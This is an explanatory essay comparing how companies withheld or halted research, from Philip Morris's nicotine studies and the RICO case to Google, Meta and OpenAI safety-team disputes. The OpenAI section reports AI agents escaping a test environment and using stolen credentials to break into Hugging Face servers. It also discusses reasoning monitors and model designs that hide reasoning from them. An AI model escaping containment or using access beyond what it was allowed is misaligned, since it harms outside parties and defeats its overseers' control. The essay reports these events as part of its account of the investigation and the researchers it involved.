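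He responded to the charge of suppression by saying that DeNoble had published two full papers and five abstracts on related questions, one of them in 1982. Like the company's March count of five publications, this does not answer the charge, because the full papers from DeNoble's Richmond years were not about self-administration. Abstracts are short summaries that usually don't give other scientists enough detail to repeat an experiment.

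Campbell had a better argument about what scientists already knew. He cited the Surgeon General's 1988 report, which traced conclusive evidence of nicotine reinforcement to government-supported research in 1981. Henningfield had testified in March that he could not cite the manuscript in his reviews because it was unpublished, but Campbell said Henningfield had cited it in a 1984 review. If so, other scientists could have learned of the result, though they still could not examine the methods or data.

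But by Campbell's account, the same 1984 review also cited an abstract in which DeNoble reported no withdrawal after long exposure to nicotine, the kind of result Philip Morris had encouraged him to publish. So a government scientist was repeating the company's preferred finding while the full paper on self-administration stayed unpublished. Campbell offered this as evidence against suppression, but it is also an example of selective publication.

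If the main finding was already public, the company had little scientific reason to withdraw the paper. Outsiders did not know that Philip Morris had made the finding itself.

### Whether the company had a duty to publish

Even Waxman accepted that the company probably had no legal duty to publish the study. In American law, staying silent is usually not fraud, but a false statement can be, and so can a true one that misleads by leaving something out.

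*The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, a list of the government's charges that the court attached to its 2006 opinion, begins with a newspaper advertisement of January 4, 1954, called "A Frank Statement to Smokers." In it, Philip Morris and other manufacturers promised to support disinterested research on smoking and health and to tell the public the results. The government also charged that a 1970 advertisement by the Tobacco Institute gave the false impression that the industry had freely published all its results.

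Philip Morris was in a weaker position than a company that had never said anything about its research. It had helped promise openness in 1954, although a lawyer could argue that the promise covered disease but not addiction. It was also publicly denying that nicotine was addictive while withholding experiments that made the denial harder to believe.

### How DeNoble and Mele came to testify

DeNoble and Mele appeared before the subcommittee on April 28. DeNoble had told the FDA in February about a secrecy agreement, but in his later testimony he did not explain what had happened to it. Philip Morris most likely waived it under pressure from Congress. Its chief executive had agreed on April 14 to hand over the animal research, so the company had little to gain from silencing the men who had done it, and trying to would have looked terrible.

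The subcommittee could also have subpoenaed the two men, since a private contract does not generally excuse a witness from answering Congress. Without a waiver or legal compulsion, they would have remained bound by theirs.

They told the subcommittee about their experiments and the company's efforts to keep the results unpublished. Waxman could not have learned from the manuscript alone who ordered its withdrawal, or why a cigarette company wanted to know which substances rats would press a lever to receive. DeNoble could explain the nicotine analogue program behind the rat experiments.

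He later gave the FDA an affidavit and worked with David Kessler. In 1997 he advised Vice President Al Gore while the White House was evaluating a proposed settlement with the industry.

### The effect on regulation

The FDA could argue that nicotine was addictive without the Richmond rat studies. In his March statement, David Kessler had already cited about 15 years of research in which animals gave themselves nicotine, and took less when a drug blocked its action. DeNoble's evidence was more useful on the question of intent. Campbell had testified that nicotine contributes to the taste of cigarettes and the pleasures of smoking. The analogue program suggested that his company also valued nicotine for its effect on the brain, and had spent years trying to reproduce that effect.

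In 1995, Waxman similarly contrasted the laboratory's commercial purpose with Campbell's sworn statement that Philip Morris did not manipulate nicotine (Congressional Record, July 31, 1995). This was weaker evidence, because a company can study how to change nicotine's effects without changing a product.

In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, on the theory that nicotine was a drug and the cigarette a device for delivering it. It issued rules meant mainly to keep tobacco from children and teenagers. The industry sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four, in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*

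The majority reasoned that the FDA must keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so it would have to ban cigarettes if they came under the existing law. Because Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, the majority concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the FDA this power. It did not deny that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was deadly. In his 1994 statement, David Kessler had warned that regulating nicotine as a drug might remove cigarettes from the market, and he had asked Congress for guidance.

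Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in June 2009, with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The law treats these products as a separate category, so the agency no longer has to prove that a manufacturer intends nicotine to act as a drug. It also requires companies to give the FDA documents they produce about the health, behavioral and physiological effects of their products. A company with a laboratory like DeNoble's would now have to give the laboratory's reports to the FDA, even if it didn't let the researchers publish them.

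We can probably credit only a modest part of this to DeNoble and Mele. The FDA had begun its inquiry before they testified, and in March its commissioner had quoted the 1972 Philip Morris memo that compared a cigarette to a dispenser of nicotine. Internal papers from Brown & Williamson, another manufacturer, leaked to the press in May 1994 and added a great deal of evidence.

The two scientists' main contribution was to the argument about intent, but the Supreme Court rejected the 1996 rule on grounds that more evidence of intent could not have overcome. Their testimony may have contributed to the change in public opinion that preceded the 2009 law, but there were also fifteen years of lawsuits, document releases and lobbying between the testimony and the law.

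### The government's racketeering case

The Department of Justice sued the major cigarette manufacturers and two industry organizations on September 22, 1999. It sought to recover some of the federal government's spending on medical care, but Judge Kessler dismissed those claims a year later. That left two counts under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, a 1970 law Congress wrote with organized crime in mind.

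Under RICO, prosecutors or civil plaintiffs must show a pattern of racketeering acts, which means at least two within ten years. Mail fraud and wire fraud qualify. The government argued that the companies had run a decades-long scheme to deceive smokers, and that each letter, press release or broadcast that served the scheme was a separate act.

The trial began on September 21, 2004, without a jury. Two months earlier, the judge had found that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had violated her order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each person. The finding illustrates why the surviving copies of DeNoble's reports were valuable, although it did not concern the Richmond laboratory.

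DeNoble testified as a fact witness, not an expert, and the government did not pay him. He had already given evidence in four other smoking cases. By then he earned his living lecturing on drugs and the brain, mostly to schoolchildren, so he was not a disinterested witness. But much of his testimony consisted of identifying Philip Morris documents and confirming that they matched his memory.

### Why letters about confidentiality counted as racketeering

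The government's racketeering charges included all four warning letters that Taussig, the Philip Morris lawyer, had sent in 1986. The April letters to Mele and DeNoble were racketeering acts 71 and 72, and the September letters were acts 74 and 75.

A letter can count as mail fraud without containing a lie, as long as it helps carry out a fraudulent scheme. Taussig's letters were not false, and a company may normally remind former employees of a contract they have signed. But if Philip Morris was deceiving the public about addiction, a letter that kept its own scientists quiet could help the deception succeed.

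This also explains why the government's lawyers asked DeNoble, when he testified, where each letter had reached him and whether the Postal Service had delivered it. In May 2004 Judge Kessler had refused to rule before trial that the companies had caused the mailings, so the government still had to prove it.

Two other acts on the list bear directly on the laboratory. Act 58 is the assessment that Patrick Sirridge, the outside lawyer, sent to Frederic Newman at Philip Morris on about July 27, 1983. This was evidently the same Newman who toured the laboratory that November, more than three months after Sirridge had warned him about the research.

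The date also makes it less likely that the letter led managers to order the withdrawal of DeNoble's paper in July. A letter mailed from Kansas City on July 27 would have reached New York only a few days before the end of the month. But Sirridge may have given the same advice earlier by telephone.

The other is act 109, which covers Campbell's televised testimony of April 14, 1994. He denied that nicotine was addictive and that Philip Morris research showed smoking to be addictive. The government charged these denials as wire fraud in its case against the company.

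The list also suggests that the company's treatment of DeNoble was not new. In 1969 its general counsel approved a paper about a machine for exposing animals to smoke, but did not authorize any statement about whether smoke started disease in the rats. That September Max Hausermann, later the vice president for research during DeNoble's time, decided not to present a paper on cigarette consumption after a company lawyer worried that someone might use it to argue for printing tar and nicotine figures on packs.

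According to the government, in August 1984, soon after the Richmond laboratory closed, Brown & Williamson's general counsel asked for help suppressing a British American Tobacco employee's conclusions about nicotine addiction because they contradicted the company's position in a lawsuit. DeNoble had heard much the same reason for the Richmond closure that spring.

The list's heading calls these acts "alleged," and the descriptions are the government's. Act 58, for instance, describes Sirridge as "recommending suppression" of the research, a fair but unfriendly summary of advice that the company should neither perform nor publish it.

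### What the judge decided

On August 17, 2006, Judge Kessler ruled for the government on both racketeering counts. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), she described the ruling as containing more than 4,000 findings of fact and resting on "overwhelming evidence."

In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) found a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had charged. She found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. But, as the Los Angeles Times reported, she did not find enough proof that the companies had deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market.

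The finding on suppressed research fits what happened to DeNoble's papers, but it is too general to show who decided to close the laboratory or why.

The finding on safer cigarettes bears on DeNoble's testimony that Philip Morris was not committed to making one. He may have been right, but the government failed to prove a different claim, that the company had a safer cigarette and refused to sell it. When the laboratory closed, it had one promising compound. Nobody had shown that the compound was safe in people or put it into a cigarette that smokers liked, so abandoning the research did not amount to withholding a safer cigarette.

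Campbell told Congress in 1994 that Philip Morris had spent more than $300 million on removing nicotine from tobacco and launching a cigarette with almost none. He offered this spending as evidence that the company was not trying to add nicotine. The cigarette failed in the market, which is roughly what DeNoble's colleagues would have predicted, since they believed that people smoked mainly for nicotine.

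### The appeal

The government won the case but could not recover the industry's past profits, as it had sought to do, because the federal appeals court had ruled during the trial that RICO did not allow it. Judge Kessler could only issue orders to prevent future fraud, including one that made the companies publish corrections of their earlier statements.

Both sides appealed. In May 2009, a month before Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco, the appeals court upheld the central finding that the manufacturers had violated the racketeering law. It set aside parts of the judgment and sent some questions about the remedies back to Judge Kessler. According to CSP Daily News, it also rejected the government's attempt to broaden her order. The Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

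The companies then spent years disputing the wording of the corrections, which began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017. In one, the companies stated that smoking is highly addictive and that nicotine is the addictive drug in tobacco.

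## Research withdrawn or halted at Google and Meta

Three years after the tobacco companies began publishing their corrections, Google told several of its researchers to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models. These are programs, like the ones behind today's chatbots, that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Around the same time, Facebook (now Meta) ended a study of people who had stopped using its site. Both companies develop AI, but Meta's study was about social media.

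### The language-model paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and four others. They asked whether language models could be too big, and argued that developers were making them bigger without considering the drawbacks.

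"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about the energy used to develop large language models, among other problems. It cited an estimate that searching for the best design for a single model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

Another concern was the training text. People who write a lot online are not typical of everyone else, and a model learns their views and prejudices. This is hard to check when the developer has not recorded what the text contains. "A methodology that relies on datasets too large to document is therefore inherently risky," the authors wrote in a passage that VentureBeat quoted.

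They also thought that fluent text misleads people. In their view, a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning, and readers supply the meaning. This is why they compared it to a parrot. As an example of misplaced trust, they described a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" on Facebook. Translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

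"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs first, documenting datasets carefully, and pursuing research that did not depend on ever larger models. These recommendations were awkward for Google, which was already using a language model in its search engine. But Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the possible downsides.

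### What Google's reviewers demanded

Google staff need company approval to publish research. The paper got initial approval, and the authors submitted it to a conference. In November 2020 a vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names.

According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Dean told staff that the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication. He said the authors had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also objected to the timing, saying the authors had allowed one day for internal review. Fortune (2020) reported that Google required two weeks.

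Dean's scientific criticism had some merit. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and others calculated that the work behind the 284-tonne estimate had emitted about 3 tonnes. But they published that figure after the dispute, so Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited it. Authors can also add missing references, and the conference had its own reviewers to judge the paper's quality. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

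In an email that Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru wrote that she had about a week to retract the paper. She said a manager could read her the criticisms from a "privileged and confidential" document, but she was not allowed to know who had written it. Google has not published the document, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers cared mainly about scholarship or about the company's products. A commercial motive is plausible, but nobody has produced a document that proves it, whereas Sirridge's letter helps prove such a motive at Philip Morris.

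### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Gebru and Google agree that she left after the company asked her to withdraw the paper. They disagree about whether she resigned.

According to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*, Gebru said she asked for an explanation and said she would plan to resign after a transition period if there was no more discussion. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, accusing Google of paying lip service to diversity. She told Fortune that her managers then called this message inconsistent with a manager's duties and ended her employment at once.

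Dean wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, which included identifying everyone who had contributed to the review, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gebru raised the possibility of leaving on a date still to be agreed, but Google ended her employment immediately. Saying she "resigned" is therefore misleading in much the same way as the report that DeNoble "left the company."

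Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a review of the episode. In February 2021 Dean announced changes to how the company handled some departures, but Google did not publish the review's findings.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the rest of the team

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account. According to press reports, she had been using a program to search her messages for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. Google dismissed her on February 19, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

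The dismissal is documented, but the public has only the company's description of the files. Employees who want to show how a company treated someone often need its documents, but taking those documents gives the company a legitimate reason to fire them.

Google did not dissolve the Ethical AI team. The day before Mitchell's dismissal, it put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of a larger group that included the team. In May Croak said the company would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 people. But several people who had built the original team left. Samy Bengio, who managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned in April. Gebru founded an independent research institute that December, and some former colleagues later joined her. Measured by headcount, Google was expanding this work, even though it had lost both of the team's leaders within three months.

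### Why Google could not stop the paper

The conference published the paper in March 2021, about three months after Gebru left Google. DeNoble and Mele waited more than twenty years for their main paper to appear.

One reason is that the Google paper contained little new data. In an article reposted by ENN, Bender called it the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of fast-growing language models. The paper brought together scattered findings and drew conclusions from them. Other researchers could check the argument against the same sources, although they could not examine Google's unreleased models or training text. In 1983, by contrast, other scientists needed DeNoble's methods and data, which belonged to Philip Morris.

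The authors were also in a stronger position. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington, so Google had no power over their jobs. Gebru no longer worked for Google and kept her name on the paper. Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell." In her slides for a talk that September, Bender (2021) named three more collaborators, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who are not listed on the published version. They worked at Google, and according to a note in the paper, an employer had required some authors to remove their names.

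Google's pressure therefore affected the researchers more than the text. If all seven researchers had worked for Google and the paper had described experiments on the company's private models, Google could probably have prevented its publication.

### Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook

Most of what the public knows about Project Mercury comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. Lawyers for American school districts filed this brief on November 21, 2025, in a federal lawsuit against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. It quotes internal documents that Meta handed over in discovery. The quotations are evidence of what employees wrote, but the lawyers chose them, and the lawyers' description of Meta's motives is an allegation.

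In late 2019 Meta's researchers planned to ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while another group carried on as usual. The survey company Nielsen would help them compare the two groups' well-being, social lives, news consumption and political polarization. They planned to combine surveys with usage data from the apps and from participants' phones. Random assignment matters because people who quit Facebook on their own may differ from those who stay, for example by already being unhappier.

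In the researchers' first pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. The lawyers did not say how many people took part or how large the differences were, so it is hard to judge how much the result should have worried the company.

Meta then stopped the project. According to the brief, its stated reason was that news coverage of the company had biased what participants reported. Some employees were unconvinced. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison.

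### Was the study flawed?

*Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study's method was flawed. Legal Reader quoted his later, fuller explanation. He said Meta had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects," ran the pilot to test the design, and ended the study because the design did not work.

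An expectation effect occurs when people report feeling better because they expected to. Drug trials guard against this with a placebo, much as DeNoble could put salt water in a rat's pump. But participants know whether they have quit Facebook, and many will have read that it is bad for them. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start but doesn't prevent expectation effects.

Stone said the pilot had found that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped. Assessing this requires knowing whether the other participants also felt better. Suppose half the participants held that belief and the average improvement was 2 points on some scale. If both groups improved by 2 points, expectation is a poor explanation. If believers improved by 4 points and the others not at all, Meta's explanation looks better, though some people may believe Facebook is bad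 for them because it is. Meta has not published the results for each group.

The employee who saw a causal effect and the spokesman who called the study flawed could both be right. Asking people to quit Facebook may have caused them to report feeling better, but that would not show that using it had made them feel worse. Dropping a design that failed its pilot would be normal scientific practice, but it would not explain why Meta kept the result private. Nor would it explain why Meta did not try a better design, since the researchers had called the project one of their first attempts to measure Facebook's causal effect on people's lives.

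### The tobacco comparison and the answers to the Senate

While the project was under way, one employee asked whether, if the results were bad and Meta did not publish them, a leak would make the company look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping quiet. The message is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, because the employee was worrying about appearances and the words "if the results are bad" suggest that the results were not yet known. It does show that someone at Meta saw the danger of running the study and not publishing it.

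The lawyers also accused Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, the company answered written questions from the Senate about whether it could determine if heavier use of its platform by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or of anxiety. It said no to both.

The pilot does not directly contradict those answers, because the lawyers did not describe its participants as teenage girls. The lawyers also cited a 2019 internal report that young people blamed Instagram for increased anxiety and depression, but that is evidence of what they believed, not a measured correlation. Meta's answers may have been literally true, but a senator would still have wanted to know about the pilot.

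### What outsiders could learn without Meta

The result was less new than the nicotine findings had been. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had already paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections, and reported in 2020 that their well-being improved slightly. According to Fast Company, Stone said that the pilot matched public research. This weakens the charge that Meta hid a discovery, and similar arguments helped Philip Morris. But outsiders did not know that Meta's own researchers had got the same result.

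Other researchers could also repeat the basic experiment by paying people to deactivate their accounts, but they would need Meta's help to get its detailed usage data. Meta gave such help to academics who ran much larger deactivation experiments on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election. In 2025 they reported small improvements in users' emotional state. Meta had agreed in advance to give the academics the final say over what they published, which the Mercury researchers did not have.

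There is no sign that the Mercury researchers tried to publish on their own. They had reason to be wary after 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked other Meta research on teenagers. Meta responded by releasing annotated versions that played down the findings. One of the researchers complained privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus." By 2023, a researcher on a new study of teenagers objected to giving it a catchy acronym because the name would make it sound more interesting if it leaked.

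A senior data analyst at Meta defended keeping such research private, telling a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the leak had shown how outsiders misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. DeNoble had heard the same concern in 1983 about his acetaldehyde research. The concern is reasonable, but publishing the methods and data would let other scientists correct a misreading, while secrecy leaves the public to rely on leaks and lawyers' excerpts.

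Meta kept studying its product's effects. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and in 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. The plaintiffs say it never disclosed the results of the study of teenagers. Documents unsealed in October 2026 also describe Meta rejecting internal efforts to study teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

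### The litigation in late 2026

Two juries have ruled against Meta, but neither decided why it stopped Project Mercury. In Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she became addicted to social media as a child, won $6 million from Meta and Google. Meta is appealing, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). In March, a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations, which carried a $375 million penalty, in a case about harm to children and what Meta had concealed about sexual exploitation. The judge added $567 million in August, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

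A case brought by a group of states dealt more directly with hidden research. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. She did not decide whether any particular statement by Meta was deceptive, because neither side had told her which statements were at issue. When the trial opened in Oakland in August, the states accused Meta of hiding research on teenage addiction (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). In the second week, Meta settled with most US states for up to $17.1 billion, so the jury never ruled on the accusation.

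In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the same judge also let the first school district case, from Breathitt County, Kentucky, go to trial. All four companies settled with the district before the trial began. About 1,200 other districts still had cases pending in August 2026, and if any of those cases reaches a jury, the Project Mercury documents could be tested in open court.

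## Disbanded teams and dismissed safety researchers at OpenAI

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI disbanded three teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI or the company's stated mission. It also dismissed three safety researchers in the fall of 2026. These cases look more like the closure of the DeNoble laboratory than Meta's cancelled study does, because people lost their team or their job. But Philip Morris closed its laboratory after blocking particular papers, and it is much less clear that OpenAI was reacting to any particular finding.

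### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023.

The team reported its first results that December, in a paper that Silicon UK describes as presenting a possible way for humans to supervise superintelligent models. Nobody had a superintelligent model to test, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superintelligence. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and measured how much better GPT-4 performed than the weaker model. If, for example, the weak model gets 60 percent of questions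 right, and GPT-4 gets 80 percent right after training on correct answers but 72 percent after training on the weak model's answers, GPT-4 has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 60 percent, of the gap.

GPT-4 usually did better than its teacher, but it recovered little of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Developers rely on such predictions to train chatbots, and the team warned that this training might work poorly on models more capable than people. OpenAI published the warning even though it was bad news for a company trying to build such models.

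Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that several other safety researchers had already left that year. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved their team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over alignment research, which aims to make models follow human intentions. By August he had left to join Leike at Anthropic, a rival developer.

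Leike said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, October 2024). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune had reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never supplied the share it had promised.

The promise covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, to use invented figures, the team's share would still have been 20 units, or 2 percent of the new total, and the company could have spread it over four years. In August 2024, after the team had gone, chief executive Sam Altman said that 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources would go to safety, according to an article on CapEdge. This may be a larger amount, but "safety" can include the filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions,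 which OpenAI would need anyway. The company could therefore keep the new promise and still devote less computing power to research like Superalignment's.

Another possible explanation for the team's end is the fight over Altman's removal. In November 2023 Sutskever joined other board members in removing Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat and might have left regardless of what his team found. Lawfare argued that the departures of 2024 made it harder to dismiss the board fight as mere corporate politics, since researchers worried about AI risk had good reasons to stay at OpenAI. Both explanations are compatible with Leike's complaint about resources. Nobody has publicly identified a result from the team that OpenAI held back.

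### AGI Readiness and limits on publishing

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In October 2024 the team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Its economists went to work for the company's new chief economist, and OpenAI moved the rest to other teams.

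In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him. He thought some limits were reasonable, and had helped write the company's own. His reasons don't explain why OpenAI didn't keep the team under a new leader.

Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. This was the closest the team came to an unwelcome finding, but he was free to publish it and thought OpenAI's leaders would not find it controversial.

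Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, complained more sharply about publishing. In August he told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect," and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Brundage was less critical of the company than Kokotajlo, but both complained, so the limits were probably real. However, neither man named a paper that OpenAI had blocked, whereas DeNoble could name one that Philip Morris had blocked.

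### Mission Alignment

In September 2024 Altman made Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, head of mission alignment. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Achiam's team was supposed to help employees and the public understand that mission. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had six or seven members. Achiam became "chief futurist" and the others moved to different parts of the company. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization and said the work continued elsewhere.

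FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Safety Upheaval* describes Mission Alignment as the group responsible for keeping AI development safe and trustworthy, which seems to exaggerate its role. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the team did not test models or run experiments, so it could hardly have produced a finding like DeNoble's. FoxxeLabs also connects the change with OpenAI's earlier decision to remove its commitment to safety from its mission statement. That decision may reflect changing priorities, but it is not evidence that the company was hiding research.

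### The exit agreements

In early 2024, outsiders could learn little from the silence of former OpenAI employees, because many had signed agreements not to criticize the company. Whistleblowers Blog notes that Vox obtained and published the agreements that May. Departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company and not to reveal the promise.

OpenAI enforced this through pay. Employees received part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earned gradually. The paperwork let OpenAI cancel even equity that employees had already earned if they refused to sign. Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he stood to lose made up most of his family's wealth.

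DeNoble's agreement with Philip Morris covered research he had done for the company, and he remained free to say that he disliked his former employer. OpenAI's agreements, by contrast, could bar a former employee from criticizing the company even on the basis of public information. They could also keep people quiet without a threatening letter, because those who spoke out risked losing a large sum.

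After the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. The company told former employees that it would not enforce their promises not to criticize it, unless the promise was mutual. By August, according to the article on CapEdge, Altman was saying that OpenAI had removed both the ban on criticism and the provisions for cancelling equity.

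After the withdrawal, in July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that they had filed a complaint alleging illegally restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Press Herald (2024). That month, five senators sent a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asking whether OpenAI had channels for raising concerns and a policy against retaliation. Two other Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman about reports that the company kept employees from warning regulators and the public.

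Former employees still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information, as they would at most technology companies, but they could now express a general opinion without risking their equity. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 published their objections about a week later, whereas DeNoble had to wait ten years.

### Who the three researchers were

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks once before, in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

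The 2026 case grew out of a more serious incident. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

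OpenAI let two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident for six days. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Many models write out their steps before answering, and a person or another program can check those steps for signs that the model is planning something harmful. The check stops working if a new design lets the model do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read.

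On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported on a technique of this kind in OpenAI's new Astra model. OpenAI suspected a leak, and that month its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, reportedly with automatic message deletion turned on.

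### OpenAI's account

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. On October 9, the day after the researchers published a letter about their treatment, OpenAI added publicly that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

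OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not publish a list of violations. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

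### The researchers' account

Each of the three described a different reason for being dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

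Wang's case was about an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. Her inbox displayed the executive's messages together with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes.

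The three addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information and said the article had harmed their efforts to get several companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Balesni had told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

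### Weighing the two accounts

The accounts differ more over whether the researchers broke the rules than over what they did. Wang agrees that she opened an email meant for someone else, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they talked a great deal with outside researchers. OpenAI says this kind of conduct broke clear policies, but according to the letter, the company was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. If the letter is right, the researchers may have broken rules that did not yet exist or that they had no good way of knowing.

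OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile with Korbak's. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR when it spoke to Fortune. But it told NPR that the mishandling went "beyond" the work with an outside evaluator, which implies that some of it occurred in that work. METR declined to comment.

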